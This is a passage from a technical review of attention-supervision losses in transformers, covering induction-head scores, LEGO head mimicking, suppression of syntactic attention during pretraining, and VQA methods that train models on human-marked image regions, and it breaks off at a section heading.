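The two heads also form in that order. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text, without an attention loss. Previous-token heads appeared first, followed by induction heads. The model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text only after both had appeared.

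### Scoring the two heads

The previous-token score is the average attention weight that a head puts on the token just before the current one. Writing a(i, j) for the weight that position i gives to position j, the score for a sequence of n tokens is:

P = 1/(n − 1) · Σ a(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

The prefix-matching score, also called the induction score, requires a sequence of N random tokens followed by an exact copy. For each token in the copy, it measures the weight on the token that followed the original. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define it as:

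I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

The sum leaves out the final token, which has no next token to predict. The table below applies both scores to the sequence K R T K R T, where N is 3, using invented weights.

| Position | Token | Previous-token head: weight on the token before | Induction head: weight on the token after the earlier copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | – | – |
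| 2 | R | 0.9 | – |
| 3 | T | 0.9 | – |
| 4 | K | 0.8 | 0.6 (on R at position 2) |
| 5 | R | 0.8 | 0.8 (on T at position 3) |
| 6 | T | 0.6 | – |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Short sequences inflate the scores of weak heads. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the current and earlier positions would have a previous-token score of 0.29 here and a prefix-matching score of 0.225. On the sequences Bajaj and colleagues used, which were 1,000 random tokens followed by a copy, the same head would have a prefix-matching score of about 0.0007.

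### A loss that asks for both heads

To train a previous-token head in layer 1 and an induction head in layer 2, a researcher could add two cross-entropy terms to the task loss. With a for the weights of the layer 1 head and b for those of the layer 2 head, the objective is:

L = L_task + λ (L_prev + L_ind)

L_prev = −1/(2N − 1) · Σ log a(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to 2N

L_ind = −1/(N − 1) · Σ log b(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

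For the weights in the table, L_prev is 0.23 and L_ind is 0.37. Subtracting each score from 1 would give 0.2 and 0.3, but that loss would give a saturated head only a weak gradient.

The length N has to vary between training examples so that the layer 2 head must find its target by content. If every sequence had three tokens before the copy, the head could minimise its loss by always attending two positions back. It would then get a perfect prefix-matching score without using the previous-token head.

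When distances vary, L_ind also helps to train the copying in layer 1. Its gradient passes back through the keys of the induction head to the matrices that determine what the previous-token head copies. However, the gradient could instead train another head in layer 1 to supply the same information, in which case the assigned head would have the right attention pattern but no effect.

The loss also trains only one of the two properties that define an induction head. Olsson and colleagues require both prefix matching and copying, where copying means that the head's output raises the probability of the token it attends to. L_ind trains the prefix matching, but its gradient doesn't reach the head's value and output matrices, so only the task loss trains the copying.

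### How much of a stage its pattern captures

One way to measure what a pattern contributes is to replace a head's computed attention weights with idealised ones and see how much of the model's performance remains. In a replication reported in Olsson and colleagues' paper, idealised previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference, while a simple idealised induction pattern recovered only about 65%.

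The previous-token pattern is therefore a nearly complete description of where that head needs to attend, but the simple induction pattern omits some of the induction head's useful attention. The omitted part may include matching on several recent tokens instead of just the current one, which Olsson and colleagues' definition allows. They also suggest that in larger models the heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones. A strong loss towards the simple pattern could remove these refinements from a head that had already learned them.

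Heads with high prefix-matching scores affect copying in larger models. Bajaj and colleagues gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. They measured the probability the models gave to the word that had originally followed it. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was 0.0042 with the highest-scoring head disabled and 0.0002 with the top 100 disabled. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.043 to 0.014. The probability hardly changed in Llama-3.1-8B, which had barely favoured that word to begin with. Disabling 100 randomly chosen lower-scoring heads raised the probability in every model except the base version of Gemma.

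The scores are harder to interpret. Average scores range from 0.26 to 0.54 across the models, and Bajaj and colleagues report that most heads within a model have similar scores. Under the formula above, a head with some other function should score close to zero, so the published scores may be on a different scale. The ranking of heads could still be right, and the experiment depends only on that.

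### Chained assignments and mimicked attention

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, trained heads towards assigned patterns and then tested the networks on a longer chain of reasoning. LEGO stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations. Its main task presents a list of assignments in random order, such as:

c = −b; a = +1; d = +c; b = −a

The model has to output the value of every variable, which here means a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1. The main experiments used chains of 12 variables. Training gave the correct answers for only the first six, and the test covered all 12. The training inputs already contained 12 shuffled assignments, so the length of the text was familiar and only the longer reasoning was new. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) frames this task as state tracking, in which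 a model applies a list of actions in order and keeps track of the result.

Each step in the chain needs two kinds of information transfer. Association connects two occurrences of the same variable, such as the a in "b = −a" and the a in "a = +1". Manipulation moves a value within an assignment and applies the sign, such as from a to b in "b = −a". Association depends on matching tokens, regardless of their position, while manipulation depends on nearby positions.

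Zhang and colleagues compared BERT with ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. When trained from random weights, both learned the six variables they were trained on. BERT was only slightly better than chance on the seventh, while ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and better than chance on the ninth. Pretrained BERT also did much better on the longer chains than BERT trained from scratch, and learned in far fewer passes through the data.

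Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens had no observed effect on performance, which suggests that pretraining did not help simply by teaching BERT what these symbols mean. Before any training on the LEGO task, some heads in pretrained BERT already attended to other occurrences of the same token in LEGO inputs, and others attended to nearby tokens.

To find out whether these patterns explained the benefit of pretraining, they trained fresh networks to produce them. This procedure, which they call mimicking, worked as follows:

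1. In every layer, choose two heads at random, one for association and one for manipulation. Leave the other heads unconstrained.
2. Generate sequences of random tokens, with no text or reasoning problems.
3. For the association head, divide the target weight evenly among all other occurrences of the same token, with none on the token itself.
4. For the manipulation head, use target weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, centred on the current position.
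5. Train the network to match these targets, then stop using the attention loss and train on LEGO.

In "a = + 1 ; b = − a ;", the association target for the first a puts all its weight on the second a. The manipulation target for the minus sign puts 0.4 on the sign itself, 0.2 each on "=" and "a", and 0.1 each on "b" and ";".

The mimicking loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The published formula puts the attention weights first and the target second, which would make the loss infinite whenever the target is zero and the attention weight isn't. The code presumably adds a small constant or reverses the order. In the reverse order, the loss equals cross-entropy minus a constant, so it has the same gradient as cross-entropy.

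Mimicked BERT did much better on the longer chains than BERT with ordinary random weights, although it was prepared without real data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of pretraining came from these attention patterns. They plot the results as curves and don't give exact accuracies. On a harder version of the task, in which each variable has six possible values, mimicking matched pretraining and sometimes beat it. No model did well on that version with more than one extra variable, so starting from better weights did not lead to a general rule for chains of any length.

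Accuracy varied considerably between runs. The researchers plotted three runs to confirm the advantages of ALBERT and of pretraining, but did not do this for mimicking. They also tried other shapes for the manipulation target. Performance hardly changed as long as the pattern was local and the same at every position, so the exact weights matter little. A run with association targets on randomly chosen tokens would have shown whether the benefit depends on matching identical tokens or only on giving two heads in each layer a clear pattern.

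Mimicking ends before training on LEGO begins, so the task loss can change the heads. Better accuracy therefore doesn't show that the heads kept their assigned roles.

Assigning roles to the heads also does not determine the model's overall procedure. The two kinds of head are useful for following a chain one step at a time, but they could serve other procedures too. A network that solved one assignment per layer would need at least as many layers as assignments, yet the 12-layer models generalised better as the chains became longer, including chains of 20 with answers given for the first 14. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may not be following the chain step by step.

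### Shortcuts and continual learning

When Zhang and colleagues gave answers for all 12 variables in training, networks with random starting weights learned the last variable before most of the others. The last variable is easy to identify because it appears only once, and its value depends only on the number of minus signs, so counting them gives the answer without following the chain. In the four-assignment example, d appears once and there are two minus signs, so d is 1. If the input repeated "b = −a", there would be three minus signs and counting them would give −1, although the correct value would still be 1.

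A further experiment suggests that learning the shortcut reduces generalisation. Networks trained on the first five variables and the last one did worse on the next variables in the chain than networks trained on the first five alone. The answers for the last variable gave the networks more information but also made the shortcut available.

Pretrained and mimicked networks learned the last variable together with the others or after them, which suggests that they avoided the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because they learned faster, since pretrained BERT had solved the whole chain by the time the randomly initialised network had found the shortcut. If so, faster learning can itself improve generalisation by changing which solution the network reaches.

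A shortcut can also make later learning harder. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, trained BERT and ALBERT from random weights on three related LEGO tasks in sequence. The tasks used the same kind of two-way flip, each with a different reflection of a triangle. They trained each model on chains of four variables and tested it on chains of six, using four random seeds per model.

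On the first task, both models reached 100% on the fourth variable. BERT was near chance, about 50%, on the fifth and sixth, while ALBERT generalised to them. ALBERT also learned the later tasks faster, which is consistent with reusing a procedure from the first. BERT benefited less, and one of its four runs failed to learn the fourth variable on the later tasks. Both models almost completely forgot each earlier task.

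The depth each model needed is consistent with ALBERT repeating a step and BERT taking a shortcut. BERT could learn problems of the training length with two layers if it had enough heads, but ALBERT needed at least four layers, and at least six to handle the fifth variable almost perfectly. Both models failed on problems that combined material from different tasks. Gradually adding combined examples to the training data restored ALBERT's performance but not BERT's, whose shortcut had become entrenched.

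Redman and colleagues used no attention loss in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether mimicking would have prevented BERT's failure. The comparison does suggest that a loss intended to prevent a shortcut should act early, as mimicking did.

### Guided patterns in pretraining

Deshpande and Narasimhan applied their attention loss during language-model pretraining, with general patterns as targets, such as attention to the next or previous token. They had noticed that pretraining in one language helped on a task in another. BERT pretrained on Chinese scored 86% on an English sentiment test, compared with 80% for a network without pretraining and 93% for BERT pretrained on English. They suspected that part of this benefit came from simple attention patterns that a loss could produce directly.

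The experiments used RoBERTa models, a variant of BERT, with 8, 12 and 16 layers, trained on English, Filipino and Oromo text. In the table, the average training loss indicates how quickly a model learns, because a loss that falls early has a lower average. The validation loss indicates how well the model predicts held-out text at the end of training. Both figures exclude the attention loss.

| Model | Average training loss, unguided | Average training loss, guided | Final validation loss, unguided | Final validation loss, guided |
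|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 8 layers | 2.48 | 2.09 | 2.41 | 2.43 |
| English, 12 layers | 2.56 | 2.07 | 2.47 | 2.29 |
| English, 16 layers | 6.67 | 2.24 | 7.28 | 2.46 |
| Filipino, 8 layers | 4.95 | 1.20 | 3.22 | 0.99 |
| Oromo, 8 layers | 5.15 | 4.52 | 4.06 | 3.93 |

The guided models always learned faster, but the evidence that they end up better is mixed. With 8 layers and English text, the guided model finished slightly worse. With 16 layers, the unguided model failed to converge in the time allowed, as did the unguided 12- and 16-layer models in Filipino and Oromo. Guidance let these models train successfully, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would improve a model that trains well without it. Some of the speedup may come from other training settings, since guided models tolerated higher learning rates and needed no warm-up.

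The 12-layer English models offer a better comparison. With slightly longer training on more powerful hardware, the guided model was 0.3 to 0.9 points ahead on all four English test scores, which suggests a small final benefit.

In translation, guidance lowered the prediction loss on a large English–German data set from 1.61 to 1.60, but BLEU fell from 26.24 to 23.34. Deshpande and Narasimhan call the scores comparable, though a drop of almost three points is large for BLEU. On a smaller data set, the two models' BLEU scores differed by only 0.1.

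Attention to neighbouring tokens produced most of the speed gain. After 100,000 steps, the language-modelling loss was 2.99 with all the patterns and 7.74 without the next-token and previous-token patterns. Dropping any other pattern raised the loss by at most 0.04. The attention loss converged within 0.2% of training time, and the language-modelling loss began to fall at that point. An untrained network may need local attention before it can learn much else, which would also fit the previous-token heads in the induction circuit and the manipulation heads in LEGO.

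Guidance also left fewer heads with recognisable linguistic roles. In the unguided model, the best single head linked pronouns and other expressions to what they refer to with 68% accuracy. With half the heads guided, the best head reached 28%, although this model predicted text better. The information needed for these links may be spread over several heads or layers, so a model may still be able to make them even if no single head scores well.

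In the LEGO paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested attention patterns that stay fixed throughout training. They built one BERT variant entirely from local filters and hard-coded attention to matching tokens and special markers, and another that also kept some ordinary heads. The first learned quickly but finished with a validation loss of 1.66 and a question-answering score of 82.5, compared with 1.49 and 88.2 for standard BERT. The second finished with a loss of 1.47 and a score of 88.1. Fixed patterns can therefore replace some of the learned attention if other heads remain free to learn.

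Deshpande and Narasimhan did not use a compositional split, so their gains are weak evidence about generalisation to new combinations. A more direct experiment could train a network on LEGO with the association and manipulation losses on throughout, withholding the later variables as before. It would need several seeds, a baseline without the attention losses, and a control with equally sharp but wrong targets. Disabling the assigned heads one at a time would then show whether any gain depended on them.

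### Stages that form without an attention loss

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced how a small transformer combined rules and symbols without any attention targets. Each problem defines symbols and a function by example, then asks the model to apply the function to other symbols:

A = red; B = blue; D = pink; B S D = pink blue pink. What is A S B?

The function S outputs the second argument, the first, and the second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The network has an encoder and a decoder, each with two layers of eight heads. After training on 10,000 problems, it solved 94% of 2,000 new ones.

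Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, disabling heads to find which ones supplied the necessary information. The main heads form this chain:

| Head | Where it attends | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Question-broadcast | From each symbol in the definitions to the same symbol in the question | The symbol's position in the question |
| Primitive-pairing | From each colour to its symbol | That position, now attached to the colour |
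| Primitive- and function-retrieval | From each colour in the function's example to its symbol and to S | The position of the matching argument in the example |
| Right-hand-side scanner | From each output step to the corresponding colour in the function's example | The argument position needed at this step |
| Output | From the output step to the colour with the matching position | The colour to write |

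For the first output, the scanner finds "pink" at the start of the function's example. Pink belongs to D, the third token in "B S D", so the output head selects the colour of B, the third token in "A S B", which is blue. The next colour in the example belongs to B, the first token, so the output head selects the colour of A, which is red.

The question-broadcast head attends to identical tokens, much like the association heads in LEGO. It contributes the position of the matching token to the answer, which an attention map doesn't show.

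Tang and colleagues tested the chain by swapping the positions that the question-broadcast head supplied for A and B. As predicted, the output head's attention shifted to the other colour, whereas randomly shuffling the positions caused no systematic shift. But accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%. Other heads duplicated some of the work, and disabling any single head made little difference. In such a network, training one head to follow a pattern would not guarantee that the answer depended on it.

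A second model, with three layers in each half and four heads per layer, developed a similar circuit and reached 96.0% accuracy on a larger version of the task. The network learned clear stages that worked for new symbols and functions but not for a different word order. Moving the function symbol from "A S B" to "S A B" reduced accuracy to chance. The original test problems were new combinations, but they came from the same generator as the training problems and kept the function symbol in second place.

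*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) examined whole layers instead of individual heads. The task used sequences generated by a hierarchy of rules, and the tests included new combinations of known rules. Liu defined a layer's specialisation as how much its attention varied with a token's place in the hierarchy. On new combinations, the most specialised layer was the second in a model that read from left to right and the last of six in a model that read in both directions.

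Head specialisation rose quickly while the models memorised their training data, then levelled off as they learned to handle similar sequences. Liu argues that this specialisation may be necessary for compositional reasoning. The timing only weakly supports this. As the models began to generalise to new combinations, the average specialisation score changed little in the bidirectional model and fell from about 0.6 to 0.5 in the left-to-right model. Liu attributes the fall to the work becoming concentrated in the first layer. Disabling that layer's specialised heads could test this explanation.

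## Syntactic attention raised or suppressed during pretraining

The heads in the induction circuit and in LEGO attend by position or by matching tokens. Other heads in language models attend between a word and the word it depends on grammatically, in either direction. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) used an attention loss during pretraining to strengthen this pattern in some networks and weaken it in others.

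A dependency parse gives every word in a sentence but one a parent, the word it modifies or completes. In "Hungry dogs chase cats", the parent of "Hungry" is "dogs", and the parent of both "dogs" and "cats" is "chase", which has no parent. Chen and colleagues test an attention head on a word by finding the other word with the highest attention weight to or from it. They count the head as correct if that other word is the parent. For each grammatical relation, such as subject or object, they use whichever head is correct most often.

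Suppose the best heads link "Hungry" to "dogs" and "dogs" to "chase", but link "cats" to "dogs". Two of the three parents are right, so the syntactic score, usually called the unlabeled attachment score, is 0.67. Chen and colleagues computed it on annotated newspaper text and used an automatic parser to label the training data.

Every parent word in this sentence is next to its child, as is common in English. Attention heads that only attend to neighbouring words can therefore get part of the score without following grammar.

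### A loss with two signs

The networks were BERT models with 12 layers, which learn by predicting tokens hidden from the input. Chen and colleagues added a term for every parent–child pair (x, y) in the text:

L = L_task + λ · Σ γ(x, y)

γ(x, y) = max a(x, y) + max a(y, x)

Each maximum runs over all heads in all layers. A positive λ penalises attention between parents and children, and a negative λ rewards it.

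For each pair and direction, this loss gives a gradient only to the head with the highest weight, whichever head that is. Promotion can succeed with one strong head per pair, but suppression has to lower the weights in every head, because the gradient moves to another head once the strongest head's weight drops below that head's.

The penalty can be large even though λ was only 0.001 for suppression. A training sequence with 400 words has nearly 400 pairs, each contributing at most 2 before multiplying by λ, so the penalty can reach about 0.8. For comparison, the ordinary network's language-modelling loss was 1.77 after 100,000 steps.

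### Promotion, suppression and early release

In ordinary training, the syntactic score jumped within a brief window. Soon afterwards, the networks began to improve quickly on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A network passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, such as "These patients do respect themselves" over "These patients do respect himself". Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

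Chen and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that promoted syntactic attention throughout, suppressed it throughout, or suppressed it only for the first part. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last row shows the best of the schedules that stopped suppression early. They fine-tuned each network on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
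|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Promoting syntactic attention made the syntactic score rise sooner and improved the language-modelling loss early on, but the network ended up much worse at predicting text. Its grammar score hardly changed. Text prediction may have worsened because the reward has no stopping point, so it keeps pulling attention towards syntactic parents and children even when other words would be more useful.

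Suppression prevented the jump in the syntactic score and the rise on BLiMP that normally follows it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar. That conclusion is a little strong, since at 300,000 steps the suppressed networks still scored 0.12 above chance on BLiMP, about half the margin of the ordinary ones. Both standard errors were 0.05, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

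The networks whose syntactic attention was suppressed first learned a different way to predict text. Their loss began to fall sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training, and for a while they predicted text better than the other networks. Chen and colleagues think they were using distant context, because their attention depended less on how close a word was, and their predictions improved first with long stretches of text and only later with short ones.

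In earlier work, the schedule of an attention loss was a design choice. Here it became the experimental variable, as Chen and colleagues suppressed the pattern for different lengths of time and then set λ to zero:

- After a brief suppression, the syntactic score jumped sooner and further than in ordinary training.
- Releasing the networks around step 6,000, during the sharp fall in the loss, gave the worst results on every measure.
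- After longer suppression, the jump never came, but the damage was smaller than for a release at around step 6,000.

The networks ranked in much the same order when each trained for exactly 50,000 steps after its release, so having less time to recover does not by itself explain why the late-released networks did worse.

The benefit of early release is less certain than the harm of bad timing. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because that schedule had the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps, so a comparison at that point favours it. The advantage was only 0.02 and had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

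### Why two directions are better than one

Observation alone gives conflicting evidence. Within a training run, the syntactic score rises just before the grammar score, as it would if grammar depended on syntactic attention. But a network learns many things at about the same time, so the order could be a coincidence. Across 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores.

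Suppression on its own would also be ambiguous, because any disruptive extra loss might make a network worse at grammar. But the promoted networks did better on BLiMP than the suppressed ones (0.74 against 0.67) despite a much higher language-modelling loss (2.39 against 2.02), so general damage can't explain the whole drop in grammar under suppression. When early suppression shifted the jump in the syntactic score, the rise on BLiMP still followed it, which is some further evidence that syntactic attention and grammar are linked.

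The loss may still have changed something besides syntactic attention. Parents and children are often close together, so penalising attention between them partly penalises local attention, and the suppressed networks did attend less to nearby words. Deshpande and Narasimhan's experiments suggest that networks need local attention to learn language at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their loss could have affected a related factor, though they expect any such factor to be closely tied to syntax. They don't report a good control, which would penalise attention between unrelated words that are just as far apart as the real parents and children.

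*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models (2025)* ran a similar control on models that write out a sentence's tree along with its words, replacing the real trees with trivial ones that always branch left or always branch right. Both versions predicted text less well and did significantly worse on grammar tests, so the extra computation from longer sequences doesn't explain the benefit of trees in those models.

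### Follow-ups in left-to-right models

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) applied the suppressing form of the loss to two-layer GPT-2 models, which read only from left to right. With λ at 0.001, the syntactic score rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With λ at 0.01, it hardly rose. BLiMP accuracy was highest without suppression and lowest with λ at 0.01. These results extend Chen and colleagues' finding to another kind of model and to two strengths of the loss.

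Networks that score near zero must have learned to avoid attending to syntactic parents, because a network that attended to nearby words without regard to grammar would still attend to many parents by chance. This avoidance may explain part of the drop on BLiMP.

The researchers mainly wanted to know why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training. Suppressing syntactic attention mostly improved the fit to reading times, and better grammar and a closer match to human readers did not go together in this study.

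A loss on repeated random sequences also suppressed induction heads. The repeated part varied from 50 to 512 tokens. The highest prefix-matching score stayed close to zero throughout training, and earlier text helped the models less in predicting later text. An attention loss can evidently block this two-stage circuit in addition to a grammatical pattern.

An attention pattern that a network needs during training may matter less after training. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in the fully trained GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects. They used 48 sentences with beginnings such as "The flower by the bed is", each with one continuation that suits the first noun ("blooming") and one that suits the second ("made"). At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the second noun, "bed" in this example.

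A preference score of 1 means the model behaves as it does after "The flower is", and 0 means it behaves as it does after "The bed is". The forced attention lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. Four randomly chosen heads had a larger effect than the four grammatical heads in 12.3% of resampled comparisons, too often to show that the grammatical heads are special. The figure was 3.5% on a measure that covers every possible next word.

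Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network also carry the information, or that the heads are left over from an earlier stage of training when they mattered more. The second explanation would reconcile their result with Chen and colleagues', but they couldn't test it because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints aren't public. Other heads seem to matter in fully trained models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models (2026)* amplified the output of three heads in Pythia 1B, and accuracy improved or held steady on BLiMP sentences where a phrase appears outside its usual position, as in questions.

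### One head trained on grammatical parents

Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, had earlier used grammatical parents as attention targets for semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. They trained one head with cross-entropy to attend from each word to its parent, and gave the other heads no attention targets. During training, the later layers received the correct parents instead of the head's own attention weights. At test time, the network could use its own attention weights or parents from a separate parser.

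All the networks learned from newspaper text. The out-of-domain test used the Brown corpus, which contains other kinds of writing. The table gives F1 scores with two types of word vector, GloVe (one fixed vector per word) and ELMo.

| Network | News, GloVe | Brown, GloVe | News, ELMo | Brown, ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No syntax | 83.72 | 71.51 | 86.09 | 76.35 |
| Trained head, own parents | 83.61 | 71.91 | 86.55 | 78.05 |
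| Trained head, separate parser | 84.99 | 74.66 | 86.90 | 78.25 |

With its own attention and GloVe vectors, the network roughly tied with the version without syntax. With ELMo, it gained 0.5 points on news and 1.7 on Brown. The paper's headline gains, 2.5 points on news and more than 3.5 on Brown, are for the GloVe network using the separate parser, measured against earlier published systems. The network without syntax already beat the best earlier single system by 1.2 points on news, so about half of the news gain did not come from the attention loss.

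The experiment, which changed only one head's attention, gives better evidence on whether the network uses its attention. On the 12% of sentences where the head's parents contained a mistake and the separate parser's were all correct, switching to the parser's parents raised the average F1 from 74.3 to 77.0. On the 4% where the head was right and the parser wrong, the same switch lowered it from 79.7 to 77.7. Training the later layers on correct parents probably encouraged the network's dependence on this head, because the head's output was then always reliable. It may also have left those layers badly prepared for the head's own mistakes.

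Oracle attention, with the correct parents inserted at test time, raised the GloVe score on the development data from 82.2 to 86.8.

### Trees without prescribed attention weights

A loss can also impose grammatical structure without specifying where any head should attend. *Injecting Syntactic Sub-Networks in Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2024) applies the loss to hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. A parser brackets the phrases in each sentence, and the loss trains the hidden states to reflect those brackets.

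The paper reports up to 10% lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) on text unlike the training data, and scores up to 9.5 points higher on tests of syntactic generalisation. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' networks became much worse at predicting text when trained to promote syntactic attention. This difference suggests that the damage came from using up attention, not from learning syntax as such, but the models and losses differ in too many other ways to settle this.

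In *Tree-Planted Transformers*, Yoshida, Someya and Oseki train the attention weights of a left-to-right model to reflect syntax trees, so the model does not have to write out a tree when it runs. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) uses masks instead of a loss. In one design, a tree-based mask limits which positions half the heads in a layer can attend to, and the other half follow a different mask.

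### Grammar tests and new combinations

BLiMP measures grammatical knowledge. Its sentences may be new to a network, but nobody removed particular constructions from the pretraining text, which contains many examples of "themselves" after a plural subject. The newspaper test for semantic roles is close to an i.i.d. split. The Brown test changes the vocabulary and style and probably includes some new combinations, but Strubell and colleagues didn't control which ones. Tree regularisation's gains on unfamiliar text have the same limitation.

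*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* comes closer to a test of compositional generalisation. It uses five artificial data sets to examine whether transformers tend to learn rules based on hierarchical structure rather than word order. For example, a network trained to turn "The dogs will bark" into "Will the dogs bark?" could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause, and both rules work for simple sentences. They give different results for "The dogs that can swim will bark", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Can the dogs that swim will bark?"

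Transformers trained to predict the next token consistently generalised by structure, while those trained with other objectives, such as classification, often did not. Structural generalisation therefore doesn't require a loss on attention. Pruning also uncovered subnetworks within the same model that followed different rules, so a head with a clear grammatical pattern could belong to a subnetwork that doesn't determine the answer.

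## Attention directed at the right part of an image

In visual question answering, a model gives a short answer to a question about an image, such as "What color are the bananas?" People can mark the part of the image that answers the question, so the attention targets don't have to come from a word aligner or a parser. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected such marks by showing people a blurred image and asking them to sharpen the regions they needed. The attention maps of models at that time did not seem to match these regions. Qiao and Dong (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a second network to produce human-like maps for a whole data set, used them as attention targets, and reported more accurate attention and better answers.

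Image researchers have also trained models with the same extra loss on deliberately wrong targets, a control that most of the language experiments lack.

### Answers that don't need the image

Many answers are easy to guess from the question alone. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that overwhelmingly answer "2" to "how many" questions and "white" to questions about colour. A network that never received the image scored 43.0% on VQA v2, a standard data set, compared with 59.7% for the best model tested.

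The VQA-CP split (CP stands for "changing priors") rearranges the data so that common answers in training are rare in the test. It groups questions that begin with the same words and have the same answer, such as every "What color is the...?" question answered "white", and puts each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. In the first version, the most frequent answer to "What sport...?" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. On the second version, the best model's accuracy fell to 36.3%, and the accuracy of the network without images fell to 16.0%.

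This split is better described as a distribution shift than as compositional, which is what *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls it. It withholds pairings of question type and answer but doesn't control which combinations of objects and properties are new. A model can also improve on it just by losing its preference for the common training answers, without combining anything.

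*C-VQA* (2017) introduced a split that better fits the definition of a compositional split. In an example from *The Promise of Premise* (2017), the test asks "What color is the plate?" and the answer is "green". The training set has a green apple and a question about the number of plates, but it doesn't pair this question with this answer. All the models tested did significantly worse on C-VQA than on the original data. Agrawal and colleagues note that its answer frequencies hardly change between training and test, so guessing common answers still helps. The two best-known methods for training models on human-marked regions used VQA-CP.

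### Two losses on importance

Both methods start from the Up-Down model. It detects objects in the image, represents each one as a vector, and uses the question to assign an attention weight to each one. Later layers combine the weighted sum of the vectors with the question and choose an answer.

Selvaraju and colleagues' method, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), leaves the attention weights alone. It acts on a gradient that measures how strongly the score of the correct answer responds to small changes in an object's vector. For object r with vector entries vᵣᵢ, the importance is:

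αᵣ = Σᵢ ∂(score of the correct answer) / ∂vᵣᵢ

HINT ranks the objects by importance and compares the ranking with one derived from the human maps. Each pair of objects in the wrong order adds the difference between their importances to the loss. If people rank the bananas above the fruit stand, but the bananas have an importance of 0.2 and the fruit stand 0.5, the pair adds 0.3. With human maps for only 6% of the data, HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%.

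Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that the right object can also support a wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, their baseline answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, although the most influential object for that answer was a banana. Their method uses the same kind of gradient in two losses:

1. The first takes a small set of objects that probably matter and requires at least one of them to influence the correct answer as much as any object outside the set.
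2. The second takes up to five wrong answers that the model prefers to the correct one, and reduces the influence of the key object on them.

The first loss alone raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 47.8%, and both losses together raised it to 49.5%. For these results, Wu and Mooney used written human explanations to choose the objects. When they instead used the nouns in each question and answer, the method still reached 48.5%, even though the new sets contained only 57% of the objects chosen from the explanations. The small drop in accuracy was an early sign that the exact targets might not matter much.

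Neither method is an attention loss, but Selvaraju and colleagues also tested one by applying the same ranking loss to Up-Down's attention weights. Accuracy on VQA-CP stayed at 39.4%. They argue that the model can attend to a region without its later layers using it. An attention loss doesn't train those layers, whereas HINT's gradient reaches every parameter. They also hid objects one at a time and measured how much each affected the answer. The size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.48 with gradient-based importance and 0.10 with the attention weights.

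### The same gain from the wrong regions

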